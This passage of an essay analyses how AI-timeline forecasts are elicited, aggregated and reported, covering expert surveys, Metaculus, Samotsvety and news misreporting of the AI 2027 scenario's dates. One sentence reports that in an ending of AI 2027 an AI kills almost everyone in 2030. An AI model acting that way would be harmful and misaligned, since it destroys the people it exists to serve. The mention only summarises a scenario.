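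For occupations, the gap in years is larger, although the medians show only part of it. The medians reach a 10% chance of full automation at 40 years for people asked for years and at 50 years for people asked for probabilities. They reach 50% at 70 years for people asked for years, but there is no comparable figure for the other group because nobody in it answered a question about a date beyond 50 years. The gap is clearer among people with short timelines. Of those asked for years, 15% gave a 90% chance of full automation within 35 years. If the other group had held the same beliefs, 15% of it would have given at least 90% for 50 years, but the highest 15% of its answers started at 60%.

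The wording of the milestone affects these answers more than the choice of format does. Among people asked for years, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the median 50% date from 20 years away to 70, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

Averaging the raw years would have been useless here. The mean number of years given for a 90% chance of machines doing every task was about 457,000. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among 875 would alone produce that mean.

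More ordinary milestones show the same effect. When the survey asked about the job of retail salesperson, people asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for 2043. Only about 15% of those asked for years put the 50% point at 2043 or later. People asked for probabilities also gave later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, notes that the two formats are logically equivalent but that respondents did not treat them as equivalent in any of the prediction questions. In a regression that also controlled for region, seniority and citations, people asked for years expected a wait roughly 30% shorter, though the estimate was imprecise and only just statistically significant.

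### Forecasts about subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found a different pattern. It surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, meaning one that perceives or feels things from its own point of view. One group gave the chance that such a system existed in 2024, and that one would exist in 2034 and in 2100. The other group gave the years in which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

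Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The average probabilities from those curves, for researchers and public together, were:

| Year | Asked for probabilities | Asked for years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| 2030 | 32% | 17% |
| 2034 | 38% | 28% |
| 2040 | 44% | 41% |
| 2050 | 50% | 53% |
| 2100 | 65% | 77% |

In the 2023 survey, asking for probabilities made the milestone look further away than asking for a year did, but here it made arrival by 2030 look almost twice as likely. The two formats gave about the same probability of arrival by 2050, and for later dates asking for probabilities made arrival look less likely.

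The study reports no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88), but the test compared only the dates at which people's curves reached 50%, which is about where the two average curves cross. Two groups can agree closely on that date and still differ by 15 percentage points on the probability of arrival by 2030, which is the number that matters for a precaution against early arrival.

### Why the direction differs

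The two studies disagree only about the next ten years or so. For more distant dates, people asked for probabilities were the more doubtful group in both studies.

A difference in respondents probably doesn't explain this pattern. Dreksler and colleagues drew their researchers from the same pool of authors as the 2023 survey, and the researchers alone show the same pattern as the full sample, with 30% against 15% for 2030 and 66% against 77% for 2100. Averaging doesn't explain it either, since the medians of the fitted curves for 2030 were also far apart, at 24% and 10%.

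Some of the difference probably arises because the forecasts were about different events. Hardly anyone in 2023 could have thought that machines already did every task better than people, but some respondents in 2024 thought that an AI might already have subjective experience. When asked directly about 2024, researchers gave an average probability of 12% and the public 16%, although the medians were 1% and 5%. The fixed-probability questions made this view hard to express. Someone who thought the chance was already 30% would have had to name a past year for the 10% point. The form accepted years back to 1950, but the question asked in what year it was 10% likely that such a system "will exist", which suggests a future date.

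The fixed-probability format also gave respondents no way to choose "never", which Dreksler and colleagues say may have produced earlier and less reliable dates. Their data support this. In a separate question, at least half of the public put the chance that AI would never have subjective experience at 25% or more. On those estimates, the probability cannot reach 90% by any date, yet members of the public who were asked for a 90% date gave a median of 2075. The curve fitting then removed any answer of 9999 or later, which a sceptic might have used to mean "never".

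This cannot be the whole explanation for the late dates. The 2023 survey accepted "never" as an answer, and people asked for years still gave much earlier dates. But very few people seem to have typed "never". A box for entering a number of years may discourage that answer even when it is allowed.

Respondents may also have anchored on the numbers in the question. Those asked for a 90% date learn that the surveyors expect one to exist, and those asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may take those horizons as a hint about the plausible range and spread their percentages across them. People may also avoid very low and very high percentages, which would raise their answers for near dates and lower them for far ones. This fits the subjective-experience results well, but not the 2023 survey, where the fixed-year answers were lower even at 10 years.

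Neither study can isolate anchoring, because switching formats changes both the kind of answer people give and the numbers they see. A better test would keep the fixed-year format and randomly vary the years. Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute because their questions can differ in other ways. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, used horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years, much shorter than those in the 2016 survey, but the question also changed from when milestones would be feasible to when they would be "achieved and made public".

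The gap in the 2023 survey did not come from curve fitting, because the raw medians also differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 17 years for people asked for years and at 34 years for people asked for probabilities. A gamma curve generally cannot pass through all three of a person's answers, and some of the fits were bad. One changed a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years to 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers, and the combined forecast barely changed.

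Fitting matters more in the subjective-experience study because people asked for probabilities gave no answer for any year between 2034 and 2100. Their 50% for 2050 is interpolated across those 66 years, so the date at which the formats agree is uncertain. Their 32% for 2030 is also interpolated. For 2034, a year they were asked about, the gap is about 9 points instead of 16. The raw answers still show the reversal. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a median of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, while those asked for years put 10% at 2030, 50% at 2050 and 90% at 2100.

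Comparing the two surveys suggests that the question format can even change which milestone seems nearer. Researchers who were asked for a year gave later dates for subjective experience (2030, 2050 and 2100) than for machines that do every task (about 2028, 2043 and 2073). Researchers who were asked for a probability gave subjective experience a 25% chance within ten years and machines that do every task only 10%. The surveys were seven months apart and worded differently, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the random splits, but it is still a reason not to rank milestones by comparing a year from one survey with a percentage from another.

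### Other ways of asking

Psychologists have found format effects outside AI. In ten studies, reported in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, Hu and Simmons (2024) found that the distribution people give depends on the method used to elicit it. Their earlier poster, *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (2020), describes two common methods. In both, people spread 100% across intervals of possible outcomes, using either a tool called the Distribution Builder or sliders. So even people who give a whole distribution, as recommended in several of the arguments above, may give a different one depending on the tool.

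Some methods may still be better than others. *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* compares five methods in an experiment and finds that one proposed by the economist Charles Manski in 2009 measures average citizens' beliefs reliably. This is encouraging for surveys of the public, but beliefs about a political event a few months away may be easier to elicit than beliefs about 2100.

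How respondents are paid can also change their answers. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, show that slightly different rewards can lead a profit-maximising respondent to report the mean, the mode or the median of the same belief. Gneiting made the same point about scoring rules. The AI surveys avoid this ambiguity by specifying either a probability or a year. However, they paid people for taking part and did not reward accuracy.

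### Which answer is more accurate

Randomly splitting respondents between the two formats shows that the question changed the answer, but not which answer is better. In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say that they do not know whether one format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The survey's combined 50% date of 2047 for machines doing every task therefore lies between the dates the formats give separately, about 2040 and 2057. Equal weighting is reasonable when neither format is known to be more accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat 2047 as a date on which the two groups agreed.

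Respondents may also have no distribution in mind before they are asked. The blog post *Elicitation from different perspectives* (2022) points out that asking people for their beliefs can prompt them to construct those beliefs on the spot. If so, neither format distorts an existing distribution, and comparing the resulting distributions cannot show which format is better. This seems plausible for the 2023 survey, in which only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive.

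One useful experiment would ask the same people both questions, show them where their answers conflict, and let them revise. If most people moved towards their original years, or towards their original probabilities, that would at least show which answer they endorse on reflection. The 2023 survey could not do this because each respondent saw only one format.

Outcomes will eventually test the accuracy of the two formats, and for some narrower milestones they already can. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that respondents expected many of its milestones within a decade, and that decade ended in mid-2026. Scoring both formats against what happened would be worthwhile, but the result would need careful interpretation. The fixed-probability format gives earlier dates, so it will tend to score better if AI progress is faster than most researchers expected, and worse if it is slower.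 The milestones also all depend on the same progress in AI, so scoring thirty of them is much closer to running one test than thirty.

All of these experiments vary the question put to the forecaster. They don't test how readers use the answer, and Ibrekk and Morgan's work on graphs, described earlier, tested only how well people understood different displays. A simple experiment could test this use directly. Researchers could give one group of readers the modal year of the example distribution, another its median, and a third its probability of arrival before 2030, then ask each reader whether to buy the $10 million precaution against early arrival discussed earlier. The precaution is worth buying under that forecast, so the share of each group that bought it would show which summary served its readers best.

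## Expert surveys and what their headline years leave out

The headline year from an expert survey comes from two rounds of summarizing. Each expert first reduces her own distribution to a few numbers, such as the year by which she sees a 50% chance of AGI, which hides how unsure she is. The researchers then reduce hundreds of such answers to one by taking the median or some kind of average, so the headline year also doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

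Suppose five experts all hold the same wide forecast for when AGI will arrive, with a median of 2045. Five others are each almost certain of a date, but their dates are 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2100. Both groups have a median of 2045. Everyone in the first group thinks AGI could come by the end of 2030 but probably won't, while in the second group one expert is almost certain it will and four are almost certain it won't.

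For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a standing panel of experts a wide range of questions about AI. Roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and roughly half came from disagreement between experts.

### Late outliers

An early survey shows how much the choice between median and mean matters. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Müller and Bostrom explained that outliers could only be late. Respondents could name a year centuries away, but they couldn't sensibly name one before the survey.

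This skew is separate from the skew in each expert's forecast. Even if every expert had given a symmetrical distribution, a few very late 50% years would still have made the mean of those years later than the median.

The effect was far larger in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which also produced the split-format results above. The median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years in Adamczewski's tabulation.

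### How the 2023 survey arrived at 2047 and 2116

Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the probabilities from their fitted curves instead of averaging years. No probability can exceed 100%, so a single respondent cannot move the result by centuries. The averaged curve for machines doing every task reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The curve for machines doing every occupation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

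So 2047 is the median of an average distribution, which need not be the middle expert's median. A small example shows the difference. Suppose three experts have lognormal forecasts that start in 2027, all with a log standard deviation of 1, but with median waits of 3, 12 and 48 years. For each date, we can combine their three probabilities by taking either the mean or the median:

| How the three forecasts are combined | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance before 2030 |
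|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | Summer 2028 | Start of 2039 | About 2114 | 20% |
| Median of the probabilities | Spring 2030 | Start of 2039 | 2070 | 8% |

The headline year is the same in both rows, but a planner who acts once the chance of arrival before 2030 reaches 10% would act on the mean and not on the median. If she thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean. The expert with the 3-year median gives a 50% chance before 2030, which by itself adds about 17 percentage points to the mean. The median is the middle expert's forecast, so it would stay at 8% even if the most worried expert raised their figure to 99%.

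Averaging hardly distinguishes a small probability from a tiny one. Adamczewski compares a pair of experts who give 1% and 10% with a pair who give 0.1% and 10%. The mean is about 5% for both pairs, although the lower estimate in the second pair is a tenth of that in the first. The geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters recommend, gives 3.2% and 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use it on the survey because many people had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the combined figure 0% or 100% too. When he capped the extreme answers to get round this, he found that using the ordinary mean was roughly equivalent to treating no probability as below 10% or above 90%. He thought that too severe for a survey that had explicitly asked for 10% and 90% points.

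The two methods differ on the real answers in the same way as in the example. For each of the six milestones Adamczewski plotted, the median of the probabilities starts below the mean and later rises above it, so it gives a narrower forecast.

The divergence is greatest for occupations. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100 they form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average reaches 50% soon afterwards, in 2116, but few respondents would have called the chance even at around that time. The late tail is stranger still. Adamczewski's table puts the averaged curve's 80% point at 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations, because a stubborn group of sceptics holds the average down for centuries after most respondents are nearly certain. (The same table gives the 50% year for occupations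 as 2110, where both the paper and his own text have 2116. The difference is too small to matter here.)

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The change from the previous year's survey drew the most attention. The 50% date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. The revision therefore looked much larger to someone following the median than to someone following the 10% date.

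Both revisions shortened the wait by roughly two fifths. The wait for a 10% chance fell from about 7 years to 4, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from about 38 years to 24. A change in a distant median usually looks bigger than a proportionally equal change in an early percentile, but the early percentile often matters more for precautions.

The survey's graph can also make respondents seem to agree more than they do. The shaded band around the 2023 curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it is narrower than the 2022 band. Grace and colleagues say this is because the sample was larger, not because respondents had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

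The headline year also depends on who is in the sample, because opinions differ so much. In all three rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America did. A different mix of the two groups would have changed the median even if each person's forecast had stayed the same.

### Which of the two years people repeat

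The two headline dates are 69 years apart, so it matters which one people quote. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

The habit has continued. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, lists a 50% chance by 2047 among its key findings but discusses the effect of question wording only under limitations. It also calls 2047 a "median estimate". Readers could easily take this to mean that half the researchers gave an earlier year, but Grace and colleagues did not calculate it that way.

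Answers to another question give some reason to prefer the earlier year. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extrapolating from those answers, without allowing for any acceleration, gave a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. But human level in one research area is easier to reach than the ability to do every task, so the agreement may be partly luck.

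The figures people quote date from October 2023, and much has happened in AI since then. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked on a forum for recent surveys, and Grace replied at the end of July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. But in January 2026, the latest post on the AI Impacts blog was still an October 2025 FAQ about the survey's methods.

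### Giving two points instead of one

Adamczewski's summary differs from the original in four main ways. He pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, takes the median of the probabilities instead of the mean, shows how far the experts disagree, and uses the flexible curves mentioned earlier, which hardly affect the result. On his combined curve, full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

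He asks people not to reduce these results to 2073. In one sentence, he would say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. With more room, he would add that the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The 100% figure is hard to take literally because it rules out a lasting ban on AI or a catastrophe that ends research.

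Giving two points is clearly better than giving one because it at least shows that the forecast is wide, but the choice of points matters. A 20% chance is well above many action thresholds, so a planner who would act at 10% needs an earlier date than 2048, and the word "unlikely" may discourage her from looking for it. Adamczewski also offers an even shorter version, in which experts think full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That version would be the least useful to her because it omits the 20% chance of arrival before 2048.

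The combined dates also depend heavily on choices that Adamczewski is unsure about. He says that using the median has a high effect on the numbers, and he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. With the original method, the 20% points are 2031 for tasks and 2051 for occupations.

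Pooling the answers about tasks and occupations is easier to defend. Readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and Adamczewski would rather it reflected both sets of answers than whichever set suited the person quoting it. But only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the pooled curve mixes a conditional forecast with an unconditional one.

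### An expert panel that allows for "never"

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey that asked separately whether AGI will arrive at all and, if so, when. The panel described by Murphy and colleagues answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

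The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The heading over these results refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves out the condition. To restore it, we can multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

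| Date | If the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

As in the earlier example with a 20% chance of "never", the overall median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the probabilities for 2050 and 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s, seven or eight years later than the median in the heading. The date for a 25% chance moves much less, from 2039 to about 2042.

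These products are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 50% that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, they give chances of 30%, 90% and 50%, respectively, that it will have done so by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 30%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives both medians. That seems likely to be roughly true of a real panel, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, but it would be better to multiply each expert's answers and then take the median.

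### What it means for a panel to agree

The panel forecast when AGI would be recognized, which may be well after it first exists. A company could use an AGI privately for a year before selling it, and experts could argue for several more years about whether it met the definition. They may never agree on a borderline case. These possibilities make the forecast later, and the 20% chance of no recognition by 2100 somewhat larger, than if the panel had forecast when AGI would first exist.

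An earlier question for the same panel had a more serious problem. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. The institute reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

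One of the report's co-authors initially defended the presentation, arguing in part that asking for a prediction about the panel makes it possible to reward accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute then reworded its report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panellists. The objection does not apply to the 2026 AGI question, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

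The same wave of the survey shows how a mode can exaggerate a change of opinion. Panellists spread probability over levels of social impact AI might have by 2040, with level 7 a "technology of the decade" and level 8 a "technology of the century". Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the mean level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. For people who had given two levels nearly equal probability, a small shift was enough to change the mode.

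The panel's dates may well be too late. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took human experts 1.5 hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. Errors over 18 months don't show how far to move a date in the 2050s, but they are a reason to treat the panel's probabilities for early dates as too low.

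### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In autumn 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 of them had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The definition, which Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* also uses, requires a single system to pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to tell it from a human. The Metaculus median for a weaker version of the milestone was September 2027, more than three years earlier.

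A forecast's quartiles can change much more than its median. In early 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. The median has since moved by only seven months, but the early quartile has moved 17 months later and the late one 18 months earlier, shrinking the middle half of the distribution from eleven and a half years to eight and a half. The early quartile had to move because its date has passed, but the late quartile's shift means that forecasters now think a long delay is less likely.

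Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group known for its record on geopolitics and technology, took the rarer step of publishing each member's answers. Eight of them met in January 2023 to forecast when an AI could pass for a very knowledgeable human under hostile questioning. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Their average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

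The eight members' individual 50% years range from 2034 to 2060. Two late answers pull the mean to 2041, while the median is 2038, which repeats Müller and Bostrom's pattern on a small scale. But the 10% years all fall between 2025 and 2028, and every member put the chance by 2030 at 20% or more. All eight would therefore have taken a precaution that required a 10% chance, even though their medians were up to 26 years apart.

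The 2164 average is the least reliable figure because it leaves out two members who named no 90% year. They thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever being built, and put the total chance of its arrival at 80% to 90%. They also gave the earliest 50% years, 2034 and 2035. If we count their 90% answers as later than everyone else's, the median 90% year is 2225, compared with 2160 for the six who named one.

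Samotsvety also gave a 95% interval for the 90% year, and it starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast. The interval comes from adding and subtracting about two standard deviations, which assumes that answers spread equally far in both directions. It is a poor measure of how much the members disagreed because their dates are so skewed.

### The forecasts side by side

The surveys and forecasts use different milestones and different percentiles, which makes the columns below only loosely comparable:

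| Forecast | Milestone | Early probability | Median | Late percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 10% by 2022 | 2040 | 90% by 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027 | 2047 | 80% by 2110 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037 | 2116 | 80% by 2843 |
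| Adamczewski, 2024, from the 2023 answers | Either of the two above, pooled | 20% by 2048 | 2073 | 80% by 2103 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes for a very knowledgeable human under hostile questioning | 10% by 2026, 31% by 2030 | 2041 | 90% by 2164, from six of eight members |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 20% by 2039 | Late 2050s, or 2050 if it happens before 2100 | 60% by 2065 |
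| Metaculus, autumn 2026 | One system passes a long hostile conversation and other tests | 25% by March 2028 | November 2030 | 75% by October 2036 |

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares groups by the year by which each sees a 25% chance of AGI, rather than by their medians. For the leaders of AI companies in January 2025, that year was 2026, though their definition of AGI was unclear, according to the review. A 25% date suits someone choosing a career better than a median does because it shows how soon they should be ready for the possibility of AGI. A decision that should be made once the chance reaches 10% requires an earlier date.

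The $10 million precaution against arrival before 2030 has that threshold. No median in the table falls before 2030, so a planner who read only the medians would turn the precaution down whichever forecast she trusted. Metaculus, however, gives a probability of more than 25% for arrival before 2030, which makes the precaution worth buying. It is not worth buying on the expert panel's forecast of 20% by 2039, which would amount to less than 6% before 2030 even if it were spread evenly over the years.

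The older forecasts need adjusting first, because some of their probability was for years that have now passed. Suppose that neither milestone has arrived by the start of 2027. Samotsvety's 31% by 2030 included 10% for dates up to 2026, and the other 21 points are 23% of the remaining 90, still comfortably above the threshold. The 2023 survey's averaged curve for tasks drops from about 17% before 2030, which looked like enough to justify the precaution, to only about 8%, because 10 of those 17 points were for dates up to 2027.

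## AI 2027: a modal year compared with later medians

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for advanced AI by several years. Much of the apparent delay came from comparing the most likely year in his old forecast with the median of a new one. He had become less confident that advanced AI would arrive early, but his view had changed much less than the reports suggested.

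### How 2027 became the scenario's year

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop. In the story, AI systems take over programming early in 2027, and then AI research. By the end of that year they have produced superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

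The year 2027 was originally Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he had given since late 2022. The team began its first draft in January 2024, and in February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's text for a general audience, explained the mismatch in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. His own median for AGI was 2031.

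The scenario's date never changed, but it started as a median and ended as a mode. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly. He seems to have had the whole team in mind, and most of its members had later medians than Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median implies only that he gave AGI less than a 50% chance by the end of 2027.

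### What the newspapers compared

The new dates came from a computer model that the group released in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how quickly AI takes over programming and then research at a leading AI company. On 27 January 2026, after a round of news articles about the model, the AI Futures Project published a correction that named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. It sorted their errors roughly as follows:

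| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with a single run of the new model | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
| Presenting a run with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

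The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has almost the same headline as the Guardian's article, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the co-authors had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and were now "a bit longer still". But it gave no earlier median, so readers could only compare the new dates with 2027, which suggests a delay of around five years for coding.

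In the autumn, Voss (2026) left out even those qualifications, writing in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates are wrong. His median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and he revised it to December 2030. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and seems to have come from a run of the model with Lifland's inputs.

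The newspapers had some excuse, because the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the comparison tricky. The model's website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, since he was the first author. A note beside the graph explained this, but journalists attributed the dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

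The model's forecast had also shifted by about as much as the newspapers implied. According to its announcement, the new version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The forecasters' own estimates moved less because they had not fully trusted the old model. When that model predicted a "superhuman coder" in December 2028, Lifland's median was 2030. After the new model, his median was mid-2032 for the slightly easier Automated Coder milestone described earlier. A headline could therefore fairly have reported a delay of three to five years in the model's forecast, but not in what the forecasters believed.

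The people who felt misreported compiled the list of errors and did not count the articles that got the statistics right, so the list shows that experienced journalists can make this mistake, but not how often they do. Nobody measured what readers came to believe.

### The change in each median

The correction also gives both men's past medians for AGI, which here means the expert-level AI described earlier. If a bare year stands for its midpoint, as in the project's own graph, the changes are:

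| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| Voss's comparison | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

Kokotajlo's change of mind was still substantial. Over nine months, the time left until his median date grew from a little over three years to almost five. But he had made much larger changes before, toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

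The change would also have made no difference to some decisions. A planner who relied on Kokotajlo's forecast would have needed a probability above 10% to justify the $10 million precaution against AGI before 2030. His median of 2028 in April 2025 put that probability above 50%, and his January 2026 forecast still put it above 28%. The planner should have bought the precaution on either forecast, although a headline about a seven-year delay might have persuaded her not to.

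### Running a model once at its medians

The new dates in most of the articles came from running the model once with every input set to its median. Depending on how the inputs combine, this can give an earlier date than the median of many simulations, as a previous example showed, or a later one.

Suppose two research projects have independent durations, each equally likely to be 4, 8 or 16 years. The nine possible combinations are then equally likely. A single run at the medians gives each project 8 years.

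| What the milestone needs | Single run at the medians | Median of the nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Either project | 8 years | 4 years |
| Both projects, one after the other | 16 years | 20 years |

If either project is enough, the milestone arrives when the faster one finishes. Five of the nine combinations include a 4-year project, so the median is 4 years. If the milestone needs both projects, one after the other, the totals are 8, 12, 12, 16, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 32 years, and the median is 20. A real model of AI progress has features of both kinds, so it's hard to guess whether the single run will be too early or too late.

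In the new model, a single run with median inputs apparently gave a later date than the median of the simulations. The single run gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, while the simulations with Lifland's inputs had a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Part of that gap exists because a superhuman coder is the harder milestone, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of the statistic. The announcement also blurred the distinction between the two statistics by referring to "medians" of 2027 to 2028 from the old model when describing a run with median inputs.

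*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calculates a single date for an Automated Coder from Kokotajlo's estimates. His median estimate was that AI makes software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, which is an extra speed of 1 times the normal human pace. He thought this extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast, an extra speed of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's actual median at the time was November 2027. The single date doesn't account for his uncertainty about all three inputs, and the simple formula also leaves out ways in which AI could speed up its own development.

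Subtracting one median date from another can also give the wrong median for the time between two events. In the example where the milestone needs both projects, the median for finishing the first is 8 years and the median for finishing both is 20. The difference is 12 years, but the second project has a median length of only 8. Lifland gave a real case on AXRP. His medians for an Automated Coder and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was less than half that, about 1.25 years.

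### Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution

None of these single dates shows how uncertain Kokotajlo was. His January distribution, the one with the 2028 peak described earlier, has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050, according to Ord's essay for Forethought.

The modal year is barely more likely than the years around it. Ord's figures give about a 10% chance of AGI within a year, 28% by January 2029 and a further 35% over the next four years. After the first year, that averages about 9% a year for two years and just under 9% a year for the following four. With probabilities this close, a small change of opinion could move the modal year to 2027 or 2030.

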